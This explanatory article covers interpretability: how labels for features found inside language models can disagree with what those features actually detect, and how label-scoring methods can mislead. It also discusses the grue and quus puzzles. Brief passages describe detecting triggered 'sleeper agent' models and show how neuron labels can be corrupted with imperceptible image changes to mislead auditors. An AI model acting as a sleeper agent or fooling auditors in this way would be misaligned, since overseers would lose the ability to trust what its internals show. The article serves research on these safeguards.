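# When a model's internal concept and its human label disagree on unfamiliar inputs

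## What does it mean for a model's concept and its label to disagree?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers choose the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but they do not choose what the network learns. Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what trained networks have learned by looking inside them. Researchers typically find a pattern in the numbers a network computes and label it with a few words. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, that appears when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They linked other patterns to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content.

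People, or another AI system, label a pattern inside a model after looking at some of the texts on which it appears. Nobody has looked at every possible text, so the label can fit every text that has been checked and still be wrong for one that hasn't. This matters most for labels like "deception", because developers hope to use such patterns as alarms, which have to work on unfamiliar inputs as well as ordinary ones.

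### Activations, neurons and directions

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. A neuron is one position in such a list.

Many neurons in a language model respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neuron would behave if it stood only for the colour blue. It would have a large value at the word "blue" and a value near zero everywhere else, and raising or lowering it by hand would push the model's text towards or away from blue things. In some parts of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, there is also little reason to expect meaningful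 patterns to line up with single neurons (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023).

So researchers also look at *directions*. A direction is a set of weights, one per neuron. A single neuron is the direction that gives that neuron a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Multiplying each neuron's value by its weight and adding the results measures how far an activation points along the direction. In a toy layer of two neurons, with a direction whose weights are 0.6 and 0.8, a token with the activations 3 and 1 scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A token with the activations 3 and −2 scores 0.2, although the first neuron has the same value in both cases. Real layers have many more neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) computed this sum over 768 numbers per sentence for BERT, an early Google language model.

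Researchers usually call one of these patterns a *feature* when they treat it as a single unit of meaning. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the pattern to predict the concept and causally affect how the model handles it. They also warn that directions are only an approximation, though a useful one, because some concepts seem to take curved or more complicated shapes among the activations.

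### Two routes to a feature

To build a *linear probe*, researchers start with a human label, such as "harmful request". They collect texts, mark each one as harmful or not, run them through the network and record the activations at some layer. Then they fit a direction (plus a constant) so that the texts marked harmful score high and the others low. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool to study what each layer of a network contributes, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews its later use on a wide range of models and linguistic properties.

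If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain something that correlates with the labels, but it may not be the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the need for carefully chosen data among the main difficulties of probing, along with the fact that probes pick up correlations. Barez and colleagues note that how often a word occurs correlates with its part of speech, so a probe for nouns and verbs may be detecting frequency instead. The network also may not use the information that a probe extracts.

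A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second, smaller network trained without human labels to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. It learns the dictionary during training. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any one token, and the sums accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

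The entries come out of training without names. A person or a language model then reads texts on which an entry is active and writes a short description, which becomes the feature's *label*. For a probe, the label is the property people were looking for when they marked the texts. Either way, the match between label and direction is based on a limited collection of texts.

### One feature, two sets of inputs

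Suppose researchers label a feature in a chatbot's network "harmful request" after testing it on several hundred ordinary texts. It was active on requests for help with beating up a neighbour or smuggling a knife into a school, and inactive on recipes and tax questions. But the feature responds to violent words, such as "kill", "blood" and "weapon". The label fitted the test results because most of the harmful requests contained such words and most of the harmless texts did not.

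A user politely asks which medicines would go unnoticed in an elderly relative's tea. The message contains no violent words, and the feature does not activate. Another user pastes in a history lesson that describes the dead and wounded in a battle, and the feature activates strongly.

In logic, a term's *extension* is the set of everything it applies to. The extension of "harmful request" contains every harmful request, including those nobody has typed yet. A feature's extension is the set of all inputs on which it is active. If L is the label's extension and F is the feature's, the *disagreement set* is (L ∖ F) ∪ (F ∖ L), the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two. The tea question and the battle lesson are both in it.

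Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turned this way of reading a label into a test. They treat a label as a set of strings, and assigning it to a neuron as a claim that the neuron is active on all and only those strings. The set is infinite, because there are endless ways to refer to anything, so they test a sample of strings. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", a sample might hold the four years plus some strings that should leave the neuron silent, such as "pizza" and "$5.75". In an experiment, agreement therefore means that the disagreement set is empty on the sample, and agreement on other strings is a conjecture.

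Neither extension has a precise boundary. Even in that example, Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. "Harmful request" is far vaguer, since it may or may not cover a crime novelist's question about poisons. Some apparent disagreements between concept and label will therefore turn out to be disagreements about what the label means.

A feature's activation is a number, so someone has to decide how large it must be for the feature to count as active. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes two common cut-offs, zero and a high percentile of the neuron's own values. The choice changes F. Nearly all of the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were on references to the bridge, but Templeton and colleagues also saw weak activations on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. The label fits well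 with a high cut-off, but a cut-off of zero gives the feature a much broader extension. Templeton and colleagues regard the very weak activations as not especially meaningful and note that strong ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair reason to prefer a higher cut-off, though anyone using the feature still has to choose a specific cut-off and report it.

The inputs in the invented disagreement set are *off-distribution*, meaning they are unlike the data on which the researchers found, labelled or tested the feature. Inputs that resemble those data are *in-distribution*. Both terms are relative to a particular collection of data. A battle lesson is ordinary text for a history teacher, but it is off-distribution here because the researchers' collection held requests, recipes and tax questions. Common collections of English can be narrower than they look. Bolukbasi and colleagues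 read the sentences that most activated one BERT neuron in several collections. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were dated historical events, and those from a set of novels fitted neither description.

### False silence and false firing

The disagreement set contains two kinds of mistake. *False silence* (L ∖ F) occurs when the label applies but the feature is inactive, as with the tea question. *False firing* (F ∖ L) occurs when the feature is active but the label does not apply, as with the battle. If a company used the invented feature to block dangerous messages, false silence would let a would-be poisoner's message through, and false firing would block a pupil's homework question.

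A real neuron can be silent on text that fits its label and active on text that doesn't. Huang and colleagues studied neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, using labels written by the later GPT-4. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but silent on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

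It is harder to notice when a feature is wrongly inactive than when it is wrongly active. Researchers usually inspect a feature by reading texts on which it is active. If it is wrongly active on some texts, those will at least sometimes appear among the examples, but texts on which it is wrongly inactive never will. To find those, researchers have to collect texts that fit the label in some other way. Templeton and colleagues checked systematically that their features' strong activations fitted the labels, but reported more trouble checking whether the features were active whenever the labels applied, partly because it is difficult to produce texts about a concept in an unbiased way. They added that many features may represent something more specific than they could tell from the examples. As a basic check, they ran the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through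 the model in several languages, and the feature for the bridge was strongly active each time.

### Putting numbers on agreement

*Sensitivity* measures false silence. It is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the feature is active. If the invented feature is active on all ten harmful requests in a test, its sensitivity there is 10/10 = 1. Add ten politely worded ones, of which it catches one, and the figure is 11/20 = 0.55. Nothing in the network has changed between the two measurements, only the mix of requests. Sensitivity also says nothing about false firing, since a feature that is active on every text in the world has a perfect score. (The name varies. Huang and colleagues compute this same share and call it precision, a word that most of the field uses for something else.)

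In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define sensitivity slightly differently, as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those that already activate it. Their measure doesn't use the label. A language model reads a feature's activating examples and writes ten new texts like them, and the score is the fraction on which the feature is active. In one large sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that another model could describe them well. Of these, 82 (about six per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, so they were inactive on at least half of the new texts.

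*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) takes both kinds of mistake into account. It equals the share of pairs, each made up of one input that fits the label and one that does not, in which the fitting input has the higher score. A tie counts as half. A perfect detector gets 1, and random scoring gets about 0.5. Below 0.5, the fitting inputs tend to score lower than the others. Here are invented scores for the violent-vocabulary feature on three small tests.

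| Test texts | Scores of harmful requests | Scores of harmless texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts only | 9, 8, 6 | 3, 2, 0 | 9 of 9 pairs = 1 |
| Ordinary texts, with one polite poisoning request and one battle lesson | 9, 8, 1 | 7, 2, 0 | 7 of 9 pairs = 0.78 |
| Polite poisoning requests and battle lessons only | 1, 0 | 7, 6 | 0 of 4 pairs = 0 |

The same feature with the same label can have an AUROC of 1 on one test set and 0 on another. When a paper reports an AUROC of 0.99, it is easy to forget that the figure describes the feature on a particular test set.

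AUROC can also mislead, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. If two harmful requests score 4 and 3 and two harmless texts score 1 and 0, the AUROC is 1. But with a cut-off of 5, the feature never counts as active, so its sensitivity is 0.

A high AUROC can also be consistent with more than one label. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector uses a direction in the model's activations, which the researchers found by comparing activations on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" when the answer was yes and when it was no. It identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99 per cent. They attributed this to triggered and untriggered inputs lying so far apart in the activations that many directions would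 separate them. If so, the score is strong evidence that the detector works on those models but weak evidence that the direction means "dangerous".

### Where the uncertainty lies

Only the invented feature's label, "harmful request", can be wrong about the battle lesson. The feature's activation on that text is a fact about the network, and running the text through the same network again gives the same numbers, apart from rounding. Nothing requires the network to sort texts the way the label does. Replacing the label with "violent vocabulary" removes both disagreements without changing the feature.

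In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for what that pattern represents. They borrow two terms from the philosophy of mind to separate these, calling the pattern the vehicle and what it represents the content. A human label is a hypothesis about the content. The vehicle is comparatively easy to measure, but philosophers have long debated what determines content, such as what makes a representation one of cats rather than of dogs or cat-shaped things.

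A neuron is part of the network, but Tian and colleagues point out that an SAE feature is a learned approximation of the network, so its behaviour also depends on the SAE's training. When such a feature is inactive on a text that clearly fits its label, the label may be wrong or the SAE may have learned a poor feature. A test of the label and feature together can't easily distinguish these explanations, so Tian and colleagues removed the label from their test. A probe's direction similarly depends on the texts that people chose and annotated. Still, once the direction and cut-off are fixed, arithmetic determines whether the feature is active on a given text.

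Templeton and colleagues show how a feature's label can change while the feature stays the same. One feature was active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a piece of Python code. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried the same typo in two other programming languages, and it was active there too. It was not active on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so "typo" did not fit as a label. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, where nothing was misspelt. They settled on errors in code, but noted that they had not shown that the feature covers all such errors. They suspect that there are many features for different kinds of error.

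Some concepts may have no accurate short label. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no natural human description. If a network has learned one of those, any short English label will disagree with it on some inputs, and rewording the label will only change which inputs those are.

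## How do researchers decide what a feature means?

A probe's label is chosen before training, but a neuron or an SAE feature has to be labelled afterwards. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put the typical SAE dictionary at 16,384 to 262,144 features, while researchers who inspect features by hand often look at only about a hundred. Language models therefore write most of the labels and usually grade them too.

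### Writing the label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source labelling procedure that several later studies have reused. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large text corpus and record the tokens on which each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, in passages of 256.
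2. For each feature, select 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active.
3. Show the excerpts to a language model, with the active tokens highlighted and their activations listed, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. One feature is active in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat". Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentions returns and reversals.

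The choice of excerpts in the second step affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts with the strongest activations, the labels were concise and described those excerpts well, but often didn't fit excerpts with weaker activations. When they sampled evenly across all activation strengths, some labels became too broad to be useful. Other researchers add texts that probably don't activate the feature, for contrast. *Group-SAE* (2024) gave the labelling model ten excerpts that activated the feature and ten random ones.

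### Scoring the label

Researchers can't look up what a feature means, so they test whether its label helps predict where the feature is active. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method, called *simulation*, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). As Paulo and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 first wrote a label for a neuron in the older GPT-2. Then, given only the label and new text excerpts, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means that the predictions are no help.

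In an invented example, a feature has the label "forms of the verb *return*". On the five words of "She returned to work Monday", its true activations are 0, 8, 2, 0 and 0, and the scoring model predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 0.97. The test could also include "The army retreated at dawn", where the feature has an activation of 6 on "retreated" and 0 on the other words. The scoring model, going by the label, predicts 0 for all five words, and the correlation over all ten words falls to 0.76. The label was too narrow from the start, but the score drops only if the test includes a word like "retreated".

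Simulation is expensive because the scoring model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers:

- In *detection*, the scoring model reads the label and a whole excerpt, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpt carry marks, and the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

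A label can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a feature is active on the word "to" only after verbs of returning, but its label is just "the word *to*". The label does well in fuzzing on excerpts where the feature is active, because the marked word there is "to". It does worse in detection, because "to" also occurs in many excerpts where the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

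They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 excerpts. The rank correlation between the human ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The automated scores therefore agree reasonably well with the human ratings but are far from interchangeable with them. Kim and colleagues point out that different scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same label, and that different labelling models often write contradictory labels for the same feature.

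A label can score low because the feature's inputs are hard to describe, even if the labelling model did its job well. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the network produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. A label for such a feature may be more accurate if it describes the feature's effect on the output instead of its inputs.

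### A probe's label comes first

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful intent, using harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. If such a probe fits badly, researchers can change the data or the probe, but they normally keep the label.

The data may contain an easier way to separate the two groups. In an early version of the experiment, all the harmful prompts were instructions, and only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have done well by detecting question marks, and researchers would still have labeled it "harmful intent". The team noticed because an SAE feature that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating the two datasets.

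In automated labelling, the labelling model can choose any description that fits the excerpts, so a feature for question marks may well get the right name. But this method has a different weakness, because many descriptions fit the same 40 excerpts and the scoring test has to distinguish between them.

### What the test excerpts leave out

The test excerpts usually come from the same corpus as the excerpts used for labelling. They can show that a label applies to more text of the same kind, but they give little information about other kinds. The two sets can also share excerpts. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software draws both sets with the same random seed, so the labelling model had already seen 10 of the 50 test excerpts for every feature.

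The corpus also determines which features researchers can study. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the roughly 131,000 features in one SAE were never active in their 10 million tokens. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 per cent were never active.

The inactive excerpts in a test are often random, and labels are easy to apply correctly to random text. The invented feature from the previous section responds to violent vocabulary but has the label "harmful request". A random piece of web text is usually neither violent nor a request, so the label gives the right prediction, that the feature is silent. Only a text like the battle lesson would expose the error. If one random excerpt in a thousand is like this, about 90 per cent of tests with 100 random excerpts will contain none. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive excerpts needs refinement.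 Researchers can also write difficult texts themselves, which lets them test the label on inputs outside the corpus.

Tests also contain a much higher proportion of active excerpts than ordinary text does, so a label can be far too broad and still get a good score. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts per feature, although they estimate that a typical SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01 per cent of excerpts. Suppose a scoring model, using the label, accepts 90 per cent of the active excerpts and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the inactive ones. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 92.5 per cent. In a million ordinary excerpts, 100 of them active, it would accept 90 active excerpts and about 50,000 inactive ones.

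A feature's strongest activations are a problem because they aren't typical of it. Simulation tests commonly mix a feature's strongest excerpts with random ones, which saves money but leaves out most of the excerpts in between. When Paulo and colleagues tested labels on activations of all strengths, labels written from the strongest excerpts lost accuracy faster than other labels as the activations got weaker. These labels were better at ruling out inactive excerpts but missed more active ones.

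Weaker activations can also come from a different kind of text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), researchers scored features on text in many languages. The median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, so about one judgement in four was wrong for a typical feature, even on text from the same corpus. The researchers regard most of the labels as faithful, but they found that labels tended to describe the strongest excerpts, which came from one or a few languages, and so missed weaker activations in the others.

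### Different data, different labels

Other BERT neurons behave like the one whose top sentences changed from song questions to historical events. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the ten sentences from one of four collections that most activated a neuron and asked whether they had anything in common. Two annotators both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But the pattern depended on the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

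They also tried 33 random directions, which there was no reason to think were meaningful. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of them (82 per cent), about the same rate as for the neurons. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so those furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy largely separate regions, which a simple linear classifier could tell apart. The same direction therefore picks out a different cluster of similar sentences in each collection. Human error also contributes, since some annotators found almost three times as many patterns per direction as others.

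Some directions kept a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for them by checking whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, but it happened in all four for only 1.9 per cent.

A more varied corpus should help. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), researchers used a corpus assembled from many smaller collections and noted that the top excerpts for their neurons came from at least two of them. They accepted that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text. They also studied neurons that predict a specific next word, which they expected to be more consistent than the neurons in the BERT study.

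A neuron's label can change even when the images used to choose it still show the same things. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) tested labelling methods on networks that classify images. One method, Network Dissection, compares the image regions where a neuron is most active with regions that people or another model have marked as "bus", "bed" and so on. The neuron gets the label whose regions overlap most with its own. The researchers added slight random noise to the images used for labelling, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Up to 28 per cent of the neurons in the network's deeper layers then got a different label, although the network itself was unchanged.

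A label can change without becoming badly wrong. The method picks the best-matching concept, so a tiny shift can change the label when two concepts are nearly tied. A second method writes free-form descriptions, and at that noise level its old and new descriptions had an average similarity of 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. Deliberate changes did more damage. Srivastava and colleagues changed the labels of more than 80 per cent of neurons, including one from "buses" to "beds", by altering fewer than 10 per cent of the images in ways that people couldn't see. An auditor could therefore be misled if they rely on a developer's images to find out what the developer's network has learned.

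### High scores without the label

Chen asked how well a scorer could do without using the label. Chen used data from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels and scores for features, covering 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 randomly chosen SAE features from GPT-2 small. A typical run had 20 active excerpts and 5 inactive ones. Neuronpedia had cut the active excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak was on the middle token in 91.3 per cent of them. The middle token was nearly always marked in active excerpts and almost never in inactive ones.

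Chen's rule was to answer "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive excerpts, was 0.979. The language models that originally scored these runs were given the labels and reached 0.838.

The rule's accuracy of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia had not stored the originals, so Chen rebuilt them from the code and had to infer which version the website used. If the marks in inactive excerpts had been in random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would have been 0.880, no longer clearly better than the language models. A rule that only counts the marks avoids this uncertainty, because their number doesn't depend on their positions. Inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, and counting them gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

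None of this proves that the language models used such shortcuts. Chen tested three scoring models on the first 50 features on Neuronpedia and looked at the excerpts where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, 16 per model. Eleven were active excerpts with no mark in the middle, and the models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were inactive excerpts with a mark in the middle, and all three models rejected every one. These results show no sign that the models relied on the middle token, but 16 excerpts is a small sample. It is harder to rule out that they counted the marks. They did somewhat better on features for which counting also worked well, but those features may just be easier to score.

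Chen also cut new excerpts from ordinary web text at random points, so that a scoring model could not use position to guess where the activation peaked. On these excerpts, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 when it had the correct labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them, so a scoring model can make use of a label. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts, but those were also shorter, so the position shortcut may not explain the whole difference. The features ranked similarly on both sets.

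Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score that a rule can get without the label. A fuzzing score of 0.84 looks impressive next to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but much less so if such a rule scores 0.97. Chen also cites a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that even SAEs trained on networks with random weights get good automated scores. Those networks have learned nothing, so a high score alone doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

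### Averaging over features

Researchers often summarise an SAE by averaging the scores of its features. Smith and colleagues object that this gives a feature that is active once in a million tokens the same weight as one that is active all the time. In their extreme example, an SAE would get an excellent average score because almost every feature stands for one specific pair of words, even though a few uninterpretable features account for nearly all of the reconstruction of the activations.

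Suppose an SAE has 9,900 features whose descriptions score 0.9, each active on one token in 100,000, and 100 features whose descriptions score 0.1, each active on one token in ten. The unweighted average is 0.89. But on a typical token, about ten of the badly described features are active and usually none of the well-described ones. Weighting each score by how often its feature is active lowers the average to 0.11.

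Smith and colleagues recommend reporting this frequency-weighted average alongside the plain one. In the SAEs they examined closely, features that were active more often tended to score lower. They tried a training method that largely removes the most frequent features, and it generally improved the weighted scores. They are not sure it is the right remedy, because the frequent features may have a meaning nobody has worked out yet, and the training may simply split each of them into several rarer features that are just as hard to describe.

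## Can a finite set of examples fix what a concept covers?

A larger, more varied set of test excerpts would expose many bad labels, but it would still leave out almost all possible texts. Two puzzles from philosophy show why this matters even when the examples are plentiful and free of errors. In both, two rules give the same answer on every case anyone has checked and different answers on the next one.

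### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, published his puzzle in 1955. He made up a colour word, *grue*, whose meaning depends on a time t that is still in the future. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, gives a definition that amounts to this:

- A thing is grue if and only if either someone observes it before t and it is green, or nobody observes it before t and it is blue.

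Let t be the start of 2030, and suppose that people have examined 1,000 emeralds so far and found them all green. Each of the 1,000 is also grue, because someone observed it before 2030 and it is green. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if a miner digs up a new emerald in 2031, the green rule predicts a green stone and the grue rule predicts a blue one. (No emerald has to change colour for this to work, although in some retellings grue things turn blue at t.)

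Nobody believes the grue rule, and Goodman wanted to know what justifies rejecting it. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past regularities don't justify predictions about the future. Goodman asked why people treat some regularities as a guide to new cases and ignore others. He pointed out that every word a lecture audience has heard so far came before the lecture's final sentence, yet nobody in the audience expects every word they will ever hear to come before it.

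Saul Kripke's puzzle, from his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, is about arithmetic. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, apply it to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
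- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone who has only added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that they have always used "plus" to mean quus, a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so they should have answered 5. All their earlier sums fit both functions. The number 57 is only for illustration, because everyone has done a finite number of sums and a similar function with a high enough threshold would fit them all.

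The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125 but asks what makes it true that the person meant addition. Goodman asks instead which predictions the evidence supports. A feature's label raises both questions. Researchers want to know whether a feature they have labelled "harmful request" will be active on the next harmful request, and whether harmful requests are what the feature represents.

Many different rules can fit the same set of tested examples. If ten texts are untested, a rule can include or exclude each of them, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, all consistent with every test so far. Testing one more text only halves that number. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens, far too many to test.

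Most of these rules are as contrived as grue, and it would be strange if a network had learned one of them. But some are ordinary. In the invented example from earlier, "violent vocabulary" fitted the same test results as "harmful request", and a network could plausibly detect violent words. People can also build quus-like behaviour on purpose, as with sleeper agents, where results from tests that leave out the trigger fit both a safe model and an unsafe one.

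### Choosing the simpler rule

Goodman argued that which rule is simplest depends on the vocabulary, which is a problem for choosing the simplest rule that fits the evidence. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than a rule with a date in it when the rules are written in our usual colour words. But Goodman defined a second word, *bleen*, with the colours swapped. A thing is bleen if someone observes it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Here are both rules in both vocabularies.

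| Rule | Using "green" and "blue" | Using "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| The green rule | All emeralds are green | Emeralds observed before t are grue, and all others are bleen |
| The grue rule | Emeralds observed before t are green, and all others are blue | All emeralds are grue |

The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but this doesn't set it apart from "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green". Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that Goodman looked for a difference in how such words are defined and failed for this reason.

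Scorzato shows that the same trick works on any scientific theory. Suppose a theory has two laws, y = 2x and z = 3. Let Ξ be (y − 2x)² + (z − 3)². Squares are never negative, so Ξ is 0 exactly when both laws hold, and the whole theory reduces to "Ξ = 0". Scorzato reports that after 70 years no solution to Goodman's puzzle is widely accepted. His own solution adds the condition that a theory must list the quantities scientists can measure directly, and that each measurement should give a value with a single unbroken margin of error. He argues that an invented quantity like Ξ generally fails this condition. The condition seems hard to apply to a label like "harmful request", since people judge harm case by case and have no instrument to measure it.

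Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that vocabulary matters less as hypotheses get longer. He measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of its shortest description. Someone who knows only "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" and "blue" once and then use them freely. If two languages can define each other's terms, and K₁(h) and K₂(h) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of a hypothesis h in each, then

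K₁(h) ≤ K₂(h) + c

where c is the length of the definitions and is the same for every h. Suppose the definitions take 100 characters. A 20-character hypothesis grows to 120 characters, six times its original length, but a 10,000-character hypothesis grows by only 1 per cent. The argument has an exception for languages that differ in what they can express, because a hypothesis that is short in one may then be enormously long in the other.

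Aaronson does not claim to have solved the puzzle. He accepts that vocabulary could matter for a prediction about emeralds, and thinks the remaining question, why green suits the world better than grue, is more about the world than about language. Most labels are only a few words long, so they are more like the emerald prediction than a long scientific theory, and the choice of vocabulary can easily decide which label is simpler.

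Simplicity might even favour the wrong label. A network can detect violent words by looking at one word at a time, but it has to work out what the user wants to detect harmful requests. "Violent vocabulary" therefore probably takes less computation to detect than "harmful requests", even though the two labels are equally short in English.

Researchers' tools also make some concepts easier to express than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. A concept that doesn't fit these assumptions could be simple for the network and still take many dictionary entries to express.

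### Entrenchment, natural properties and dispositions

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*, the idea that "green" is preferable because people have used it in predictions for a very long time and have hardly ever used "grue". The preference has to rest on actual use, because every successful prediction about green things would also have succeeded if someone had made it about grue things. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, notes that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to this answer. Buckner finds Goodman's answer somewhat pessimistic, since the habit of using "green" may be a historical accident.

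Entrenchment explains why a person, or a labelling model trained on human writing, proposes "harmful request" and never a grue-like description. The feature would follow the same concept only if the network had learned the same habits. That is more plausible for a language model, which learns from text where people use these words, than for a network trained on protein structures.

Other philosophers have looked for a reason outside human habits. W. V. Quine suggested in 1969 that evolution made people notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive, such as the similarity between green things. An objection is that noticing grue things would have helped those ancestors just as much, because t had not yet arrived. Buckner adds that Quine's justification is only practical. Quine gave grounds for trusting people's sense of similarity as a starting point, but he didn't show that other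 ways of sorting things would fail, and he expected mature sciences to stop relying on it.

In 1983, David Lewis argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that share them are really alike. On this view, when people's use of a word fits several properties, the word tends to mean the most natural one. So "plus" means addition and "green" means green, even if people's past use of those words also fits less natural meanings. It is hard to find out which properties are natural without relying on what seems natural to people. Lewis's idea is also easier to apply to electric charge than to harm, which may include insults, financial losses and broken bones. Such a mixed category is a poor candidate for a natural property, so naturalness gives little reason to expect a network to draw the boundary of harm where people do.

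A third group of philosophers answers Kripke by appealing to *dispositions*, which are facts about what someone would do. Even before being asked about 68 and 57, the person was disposed to answer 125, and that makes it true that they meant addition. Kripke had two objections:

- Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that nobody could add them in a lifetime, so there is no answer that the person would give, although addition has one.
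- Dispositions include mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is disposed to give wrong answers. If their dispositions determined what they meant, those answers would be correct by definition.

Barman and colleagues add a third objection. The sceptic can ask how anyone knows that they have a disposition to add rather than to quadd. They also think a well-measured probability doesn't help, because someone still has to justify assuming that new cases resemble the old ones. Aaronson makes a related point about learning theory, whose basic guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the examples. He calls this the theory's most serious drawback.

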